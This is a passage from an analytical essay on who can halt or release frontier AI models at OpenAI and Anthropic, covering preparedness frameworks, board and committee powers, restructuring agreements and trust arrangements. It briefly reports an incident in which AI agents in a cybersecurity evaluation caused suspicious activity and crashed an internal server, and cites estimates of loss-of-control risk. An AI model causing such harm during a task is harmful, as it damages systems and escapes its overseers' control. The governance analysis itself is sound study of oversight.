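The delay right covers releases. For training, the important rule is in version 2's table of capabilities. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three categories, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model such as Heron would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only the goal.

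OpenAI can keep training a model that reaches a High capability, but it must tighten security during development. If the capability is for cyberattacks, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model misbehaving in place before large-scale internal deployment.

The halt in version 2 lasts until OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards, which it could do by writing a document. Under the beta, OpenAI could develop a model further only if its risk after mitigation was "high" or below, with an exception for work that made the model safer. A separate passage in version 2 does require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a document alone would not make further training compliant. But OpenAI had not yet written such a document. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online in April 2025, pointed out that the company had not worked out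 its response to Critical capabilities.

OpenAI did not name a special decision-maker for the halt, so the ordinary procedure applies. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the chief executive makes the final decision. Executives also set the standard for ending the halt, since they decide on changes to the framework. In practice, the chief executive can therefore start and end the halt.

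The rule itself gives the board no role. The board could use its general right to reverse a decision to continue, or order a halt under its power to mandate another course. Both depend on the directors knowing the test results, and they are even less assured of being told during training than before a launch, because the briefings promised in 2024 were about releases.

Directors may also lack a fixed occasion to ask about testing. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective computing power had more than doubled. Version 2 still provides for tests during development, but without that trigger. If the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. The SAG has discretion over when to order deeper tests of a model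 that may be near the Critical threshold. A director could ask about a doubling of computing power, but if the company decides that no checkpoint is needed, there may be no specific event to ask about.

OpenAI first had to apply the halt rule in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. In version 2, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed stricter controls and announced a pause only for activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI seems to have thought those controls were enough to let other work continue. The announcement does not mention the board.

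### Who can change the framework

The chief executive can amend the framework without the board's agreement. Under version 2, the SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as any other decision. The board could reverse an amendment afterwards, as it could reverse a launch. The beta version worked the same way, except that directors would have received the proposal and the evidence for it at the same time as the executives.

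This is hard to reconcile with the September 2024 statement, in which OpenAI promised that the SSC would approve an integrated safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches". A right to approve the launch criteria would be valuable because directors could set them before any launch was pending and would not have to vote on every model. Version 2 came out seven months later and contains no such right. The SSC may have approved it privately, or OpenAI may have meant another document, but the published amendment procedure does not require the committee's consent.

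OpenAI can also relax its safeguards without amending the framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided it rigorously confirms that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real constraints, and the directors would at least learn of the change from the public acknowledgement. But the executives again decide whether the company has met the conditions, and they would be under strong pressure to follow a competitor that had just launched a model.

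### The documents of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework is broader in one respect, because it counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe.

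The Preparedness Framework adds little to the board's powers. Executives, senior safety and security staff, lawyers and the Safety Advisory Group may propose changes to it, and the legal department oversees the process. The board's Safety and Security Committee and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, have a right to be notified, since OpenAI will present "material updates" to them "for oversight". OpenAI did not specify whether it will present an update before or after it takes effect, or who decides that an update is material. The deadline for informing the public is firmer, because OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of a material update.

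The Irish directors also "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, but OpenAI did not specify that this includes the power to stop a release. The directors might be able to refuse to offer a model in Europe because their company is its legal provider there, but that power would come from company law and the subsidiary's constitution.

For launches, the document refers back to Appendix B. The document says a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but does not say who approves it. In a safety incident, the response plan has staff notify "appropriate internal teams", and the published description does not include the board among them.

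On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first results on Astra, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was already in progress and that most of the framework dated from 2023. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the old framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

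OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI was "working on a framework" to codify the safety documentation that it thought should come before further reinforcement learning. On 10 November, the newest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page concerned a tool for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and violence prevention. OpenAI's account of its risk controls, published on 18 November, described a required review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

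Such a review would be a convenient time to send the SSC the file or to wait for its answer. The published rules on what the board receives and what it can overrule still date from April 2025. OpenAI wrote them when it had no Critical model and before the restructuring gave its for-profit company a separate board.

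## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreements add?

Before October 2025, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) hardly needed a contract to stop a launch, because it was a committee of the nonprofit's board, which governed both the nonprofit and the limited liability company (LLC) that ran OpenAI's business. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explained that the nonprofit could directly instruct the LLC.

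Turning the LLC into a public benefit corporation (PBC) changed this, because a PBC has its own board with legal authority over the company's business. A parent can elect that board, but owning shares does not entitle it to order the company to hold back a model. The directors' duties change too. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain warned in a May 2025 letter that PBC directors would not, by default, owe their main duty to OpenAI's charitable mission, although the LLC's operating agreement had required this.

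According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, was for the PBC to "run and control" the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. An SSC at the nonprofit would have had no company to oversee. By May 2025, OpenAI (2025) was defending a revised plan in a letter to California's attorney general. Under this plan, the nonprofit would control the PBC, own a large part of it and choose the PBC's directors, but it was still unclear whether one of the nonprofit's committees could stop a particular model.

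State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that holds charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a role in overseeing its restructuring. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a statement of no objection on 28 October. Both let the conversion go ahead in return for commitments.

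### What OpenAI agreed to

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It keeps the authority the nonprofit's board gave it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, including oversight of safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The Foundation and the PBC also agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security.

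The SSC can also require mitigation measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI ...", even if the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. This adds to the Preparedness Framework, which covers only risks of severe harm. The committee could now stop an update like the flattering ChatGPT one of April 2025, if flattery counts as a safety issue. It also appears able to do so without a vote of the full board, whereas the framework's reversal clause gives the power to "the Board".

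The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitments. Jennings's office called the SSC "a critical decision maker" on safety and security, which suggests that the committee does more than read reports.

The SSC's chair must be a director of the Foundation and not of the PBC. Zico Kolter, who already chaired the committee, kept the post. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This access partly makes up for the safety files and monthly reports that OpenAI dropped from its framework in April 2025. But this term doesn't entitle him to information that no director receives, such as a worrying test result that executives haven't reported to the board.

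OpenAI also agreed that, on safety and security issues, the PBC's certificate of incorporation (its charter) must require directors to consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

This rule is much stricter than the ordinary duty of PBC directors, who may weigh a launch's revenue against its risks. If Heron's launch came before OpenAI's directors, they could approve it on the grounds that hospitals need Heron to find flaws in their own networks before criminals do, but not on the grounds that a delay would lose a large customer. Because the rule restricts only the directors' reasons, they could get most launches past it with carefully worded minutes that present the launch as benefiting humanity.

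The mission gives directors little guidance on how much caution to exercise, because those who favour speed and those who favour delay can both cite it. In February 2026, Fortune quoted Alnoor Ebrahim, who saw changes to OpenAI's mission statement, including the loss of the word "safely", as a sign that profit now ranked above safety. His reading may be too strong, since a dangerous model would hardly benefit all of humanity, as the mission requires.

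The rule applies to directors and members of the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, though, the chief executive makes the first decision on whether to launch. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is also a director, but he probably does not make that decision as a director, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to him when he makes it.

### Who could take these rights away?

Removing the SSC's new rights would be harder than amending the Preparedness Framework, which the chief executive can do without the board's agreement. The mission-only rule is in the PBC's charter, and the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the rule. Before the deal, Dorff, a law professor, and his co-authors argued that commitments in a publicly filed charter would be "public and durable". The SSC's approval right is in a contract, so the PBC cannot cancel that right alone unless the contract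 allows it.

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to create other shares that carry a vote for directors, except in some acquisitions. Because the Foundation can replace the PBC's whole board, the Foundation committee that oversees the company has more leverage than an outside adviser would.

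Needing the other side's consent to change a contract normally protects it, but here nearly the same people direct both sides. In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If those nine wanted to weaken the SSC, they could propose the change as directors of the PBC and accept it as directors of the Foundation.

The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation to give the state advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. The Foundation must also give at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission or a material weakening of the Class N shares. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. But if OpenAI drops a clause from a voluntary policy, usually nobody outside the company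 can ask a court to restore it.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement concluded that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. An ordinary PBC is not subject to comparable oversight.

However, the states have no say over individual models, and neither attorney general is entitled to advance notice of a launch. California's office can meet senior PBC staff quarterly and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year, which is far too infrequent when a launch is days away. The states can protect the SSC's right to block a release, but they depend on the committee to use it.

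In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter (2026) describe OpenAI's mission guardians as "fully insulated" from investors, who cannot dismiss them. Fried and Reiter see this mainly as a danger, because guardians who answer to nobody may damage both the company and their own mission. They also point out that OpenAI could not easily discard the arrangement, because Delaware and California continue to regulate the nonprofit. For someone worried that investors will gradually weaken the SSC, that is the arrangement's chief merit.

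### What counts as "safety and security"?

OpenAI has not published the contract between the Foundation and the PBC, or the 2024 resolution that defines the SSC's authority. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the phrase "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice", and both parts of it are ambiguous.

An "effective" approval right might mean that nothing launches unless the committee approves it, or only that the committee can stop a launch if it objects. On the second, weaker reading, Heron launches on day 0 unless the SSC acts. OpenAI's practice before the restructuring does not show which reading is right. In September 2024 OpenAI described a power to delay releases, but its April 2025 framework left "all final decisions" to the chief executive. In May 2026 Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models in court testimony, which slightly favours the stronger reading.

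The scope of the right is also unclear. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) complain that the PBC's charter does not define "safety and security decisions". Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the company. The memorandum applies the mission-only rule to all actions and decisions SSC members take in that role, but this does not establish which matters the committee may take up.

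The table sets out the arguments for several kinds of decision, based on the wording that the attorneys general published.

| Decision | Why the SSC's rights might cover it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model to the public | The power to halt names releases | Little doubt, if the release raises a safety issue |
| Training a more capable model | The SSC oversees practices in "model development" | The power to halt names only releases |
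| Internal deployment | Staff use is a kind of deployment | "Release" usually means release to customers |
| Testing a model's hacking skills | A test can harm other companies | Overseeing test practices is different from approving each test |
| Supplying the military | Misuse could cause severe harm | OpenAI could treat it as a commercial decision |
| Lobbying on AI laws | Laws affect how carefully companies build models | It is neither development nor deployment |

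The most important uncertainty is whether the SSC's powers extend to training runs. The contractual approval right covers PBC actions relating to safety and security "as described above", and that description includes model development. On that reading, the SSC could refuse to let a dangerous run continue. It could also order a pause as a mitigation measure, since pausing training seems no more drastic than halting a release. OpenAI could reply that the committee oversees "processes and practices" in development, meaning the rules for training and not each run, and that the memorandum expressly lets it halt only releases. The broader reading seems better because it is hard to see why the parties would otherwise have included development. But nobody appears to have tested it in court, and the contract could settle the matter either way.

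The Hugging Face break-in shows why the scope of the SSC's approval right matters. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. No release was involved, so the SSC's approval right did not apply if it covers only releases. But the right can hardly cover every judgment an engineer makes about a suspicious log, because the committee would then have to vote several times a day. The limit must fall somewhere between those two readings, and OpenAI has not said publicly where.

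Undefined rights like these have caused trouble before. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for the social mission but kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements privately. In 2021 the board decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory by not renewing its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever thought this exceeded the board's role, and in 2022 it gave the licensee everything he needed to keep selling there permanently. According to Fried and Reiter, the board got the opposite of what it wanted. OpenAI's committee is in a stronger position because it belongs to the controlling parent and has the backing of state officials. But the PBC, like Unilever, runs the operations, so it can act first and dispute the scope of the committee's rights afterwards.

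### Nine directors with two jobs

Critics doubted the Foundation's independence from the beginning. One of them, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

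In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed how OpenAI was carrying out the agreements. Its five authors work for two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and call the restructuring "a major loss for the public". They nevertheless rated OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. They presumed that the contractual approval right existed, but noted that OpenAI had revealed nothing about it.

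They rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the Hugging Face incident and others. This inference is weak, because directors can consider only the mission and still supervise a test badly. Showing a breach would require evidence that the directors had weighed revenue or had never considered the question.

The complaint about staff is stronger. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the paper reports no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his full view of the SSC. However, the PBC must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free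 of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could ask for ten engineers to check the company's safety reports, but it is unclear whether nine directors who also govern the PBC would do so.

Money could also affect the judgment of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation received a 26% stake in the PBC and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement suggested that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The Foundation's directors do not personally receive the gains, so their incentive is probably weaker than an investor's, but the Foundation would have less to give away if the company moved more slowly.

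OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the September assessment point by point. It did act on one of the complaints within days.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

That complaint concerned the second director who was to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to find one, but the two directors it added in July sat on both boards. On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) from 2017 to 2021.

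Christiano is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so he votes only at the Foundation and on the SSC. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. In that job he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals seem to restrict his government work and leave him free to vote on OpenAI's models, since it would be odd to appoint him to the SSC if he couldn't.

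The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, which was for at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not to serve on the PBC's board. It probably also satisfies California's version, seven weeks before the deadline. California required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means current in October 2025, a newcomer does not count, and one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. That reading seems too literal. Even Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to meet the requirement by appointing somebody new, and an outsider with relevant expertise is arguably better for the purpose than someone who has served on both boards.

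Adding Christiano changes the balance of votes modestly. If nobody else has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. If the SSC still has the four members it had in 2024, Christiano is its fifth, and the three members who sit on both boards can outvote him and Kolter.

Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote, because an approval right does little if its holder cannot find the flaws in a safety report. He is also unlikely to treat the job as a formality. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down "as necessary". He also asked the world to judge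 OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet verify much about the SSC's approval right.

### Would these rights survive a stock market listing?

Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock market. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner.

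A stock market listing would not end any of the California memorandum's terms. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the PBC's directors, because that right comes from its separate Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N shares, and several of the protections apply only while the Foundation holds them. California would have to be told before the Foundation consented to a change of control, but to stop it, the state would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

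New investors could put some pressure on the PBC's board. Under the charter, stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of their own votes to pass it. If the Foundation had sold its shares to pay for grants, they would need only two thirds. The Foundation would still name the replacements, and investors could not vote anyone off the SSC.

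The contract giving the SSC its approval right is the least certain part. It might bind the listed company as it binds the PBC now, or it might contain a clause that ends it when the company lists. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the right will survive. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Companies going public in the United States generally have to file their material contracts, so the offering may make the wording of the SSC's right public.

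## What can Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust stop?

Anthropic's chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the company trains or releases a model, and they usually have to tell the board only afterwards. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) rather than a nonprofit parent like the OpenAI Foundation. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. A model needs the trustees' approval in one unusual situation, but otherwise they would have to act through the directors to stop it.

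Under Delaware law, the directors can block any launch, regardless of the company's own policies. The trust has no such general power because it is legally a stockholder, not the board. Its powers depend on Anthropic's charter, the agreement that set up the trust, and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework.

### Who decides under the current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Decisions under it center on the Risk Report, in which the company assesses its models' catastrophic risks and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The procedure has five steps.

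1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy, "make the ultimate determination". This covers both the quality of the assessment and "any downstream deployment or development plans".
4. "Following approval", the two of them "promptly share" their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the LTBT.
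5. Anthropic publishes the report with some passages removed.

The RSO's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", which appears to be a personal approval right. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the RSO rejects a decision that the chief executive supports. The RSO is an employee, and the chief executive can presumably appoint a replacement.

At step 4, the board and the trust have only a right to be notified, and the notice may come long after a launch. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Suppose Anthropic had built Heron and, ten days before launching it, published a report that didn't cover it. If the next report came out six months after that one, customers could have been using Heron for about 172 days before the directors received a report on it.

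Anthropic must publish a risk analysis sooner, when it deploys Heron, if Heron is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to send the analysis to the directors first, so they might not see it until it is published on launch day.

The rules for internal deployment also apply after the fact. Once Anthropic determines that a model its staff use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In the next Risk Report, it must discuss whether its decision to deploy the model internally still looks reasonable. Anthropic does review models before staff use them, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that process, but Version 3.4 gives neither the board nor the trust a role in it.

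The trustees may learn about a model before they receive the reports on it. Anthropic promises to "regularly brief" them on plans and developments, including training runs and capability tests, though it does not say how often. The policy contains no such promise to the board, but directors can demand a briefing at any time. Directors also receive quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

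### Notified, consulted or asked to approve

The trust's role varies by matter. On some matters it has only a right to be consulted, which is more than notification but less than approval. Anthropic must ask for the trustees' views before it decides, but it can disregard them. The table shows who has which role under version 3.4.

| Matter | Chief executive and RSO | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
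| An ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Approve | Notified afterwards | Notified afterwards |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with other developers | Approve | Approves | Approves |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a report | Select | Consulted | Approves |
| An extra outside review | Arrange it | – | Can require it |
| A change to the RSP | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
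| A confirmed breach with a material safety risk | Investigate and correct | Notified promptly | – |

Anthropic's executives cannot amend the policy by themselves, because changes must be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". This gives Anthropic's directors more power on this point than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework without the board's consent. Anthropic's board can refuse an amendment, which leaves the old policy in force, and it can adopt one even if the trustees object.

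The trust has one approval right over whether a model goes ahead, shown in the second row of the table. It concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to the danger because other developers' models already pose it. Suppose rivals were selling models that could break into ordinary company networks. Anthropic might argue that releasing Heron would give criminals nothing they could not already buy. If that argument "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the policy requires "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT".

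A second opinion is sensible here because every developer can point to its competitors, and an executive who is losing customers to them will find that argument especially attractive.

But the executives have a good deal of control over whether the right applies. They approve the report, and Anthropic has not named anyone else to judge whether the comparison played a major role. If they justify Heron's release by the strength of its filters and mention competitors only in passing, they can approve the report on their own. It is also unclear whether a launch between two reports has to wait, since the board and the trust approve the report and not the launch.

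The trust's powers over outside review are easier to use. The trustees can require a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewer. Outside review could help them a lot, because few trustees could find a flaw in a capability test themselves.

A review would still come late. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. The comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the trustees first see the report, after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, but for now it can launch a model without waiting for a review.

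About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether the trustees received a report, but not whether the company should have launched the model.

### From advance notice to later notice

Anthropic used to tell the board and the trust about a model before releasing it. Version 1.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023, included fairly little about who decides. Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with both bodies, and the board had to approve amendments after consulting the trust. The amendment rule has hardly changed since.

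Under Version 2.0, effective from 15 October 2024, staff wrote a Capability Report on whether each model had crossed a threshold that called for stronger safeguards. If it had, they wrote a Safeguards Report on whether those safeguards were good enough. The chief executive and the RSO decided whether to go ahead, as they do now. But if they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward".

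Those three words gave directors a chance to use their general power to block a launch, but Anthropic set no minimum notice period, so an hour's notice would have complied. The notice also gave the trustees a chance to contact the directors they had elected. Versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) did not change the procedure.

Version 2.2 shows that a board that approves the rules can relax a standard just before the company has to meet it. Anthropic (2026) describes the version as a minor revision that changed a footnote. Under the new footnote, Anthropic's next level of security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model weights. The change took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. There may have been good technical reasons for the change.

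Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It replaced the separate procedure for each model with periodic Risk Reports. Under the current text, which no longer includes the words "before moving forward", the executives share their decision after approving the report.

The trust has gained some powers since the rewrite. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, gave it the briefings, the power to request outside reviews and the say over reviewers. The next two versions followed on 26 May and 8 July. Anthropic put five versions into effect in 134 days, and its own rules required the board to approve each amendment. A director who wants to know what the company has promised about a model has to check which version was in effect at the time.

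### What became of the promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not put in place adequate safeguards for its models' capabilities. Version 2.0 kept a form of this commitment. If Anthropic could not protect a model well enough, it would restrict deployment and stop training models of similar or greater capability until it could.

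Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0. It explains in the current policy that the old one required it to make its own models safe enough whatever its competitors did. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps some commitments that apply only in particular competitive situations, such as when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

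Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, although a company can always decline to train a model.

The argument about competitors has some force, particularly if they really would carry on at the same speed, but accepting it weakens the board's position. Under the old promise, a director could ask whether the required safeguards were in place, and if they were not, the policy already specified what should happen next. Now the director has to judge whether the benefits to the world justify the risk. A part-time director will find it much harder to tell a confident chief executive that they don't, because reasonable people can disagree about it and the chief executive knows far more.

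### How the trust chooses directors

The trust's most important power, over who sits on the board, is outside the RSP. The trust holds the company's only share of Class T stock, which has no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, explains that this share generally gives the trust authority "to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board.

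The trustees could not elect a majority of the board at first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a plan to let them elect a growing number of directors. Since February 2026, they have had the right to elect four of the seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One of those four seats has an additional approval requirement. If that means someone outside the trust must approve the choice, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

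Stockholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of that vote however many ordinary shares the public buys. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its initial public offering had closed, so this arrangement is now in effect. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, hold shares that normally have no vote.

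On 7 October, the trust had filled three of its four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Its appointees were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

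With one seat empty, there are three directors on each side, so a vote to stop a model would be tied. Under the charter in force in October, the chief executive could usually break a tie, which would leave him deciding whether to overrule himself. The trustees left the seat empty for over four months, during a summer when the company was releasing some of its most capable models, and so gave up the majority they were entitled to.

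According to Zinner, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Neither investors nor executives vote on the appointments. Trustees hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026).

The trustees are not wholly cut off from the company, however. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move proves little about how he acted as a trustee. But if a senior job at the company is a possible next step, a trustee has some reason to stay on good terms with its executives.

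Cuéllar's seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The remaining trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair description of the current members. None of the four is known for testing AI models, which makes the power to call in outside reviewers more valuable.

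### How stockholders could change the trust

When Anthropic first described the trust, it called the arrangement experimental and said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained board seats.

The company did not publish the percentages at the time. The post by loops explains that the charter offered no way around the trustees, because converting the Class T share into ordinary stock needed their consent. It concludes that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as able to fill board seats and block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

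Anthropic filed its S-1 four days later, and Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The filing describes a new class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. Its holders can vote "only on certain limited matters", which presumably include overruling the trust.

If that is right, outside investors are no longer the main threat to the trust, because they could not remove its powers without the founders. The people who build and launch the models could remove them, but the founders would first need to persuade the employees, which might be difficult during a dispute about safety. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and at least 200 of them are entitled to read the unredacted Risk Report. But they generally own shares, and a long delay to an important model could cost them money.

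### Stopping Heron

Suppose the trustees believe releasing Heron would be reckless, but the release doesn't need their approval because Anthropic's argument for it does not rely on competitors. To stop it, the trustees would have to take the following steps. The times are rough estimates.

1. The trustees find out. With luck, a routine briefing tells them a week before the launch. Without it, they may learn of the launch from the news. The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of some actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Handing Heron's weights to another company might count as a transfer. Selling access to it through an API probably doesn't.
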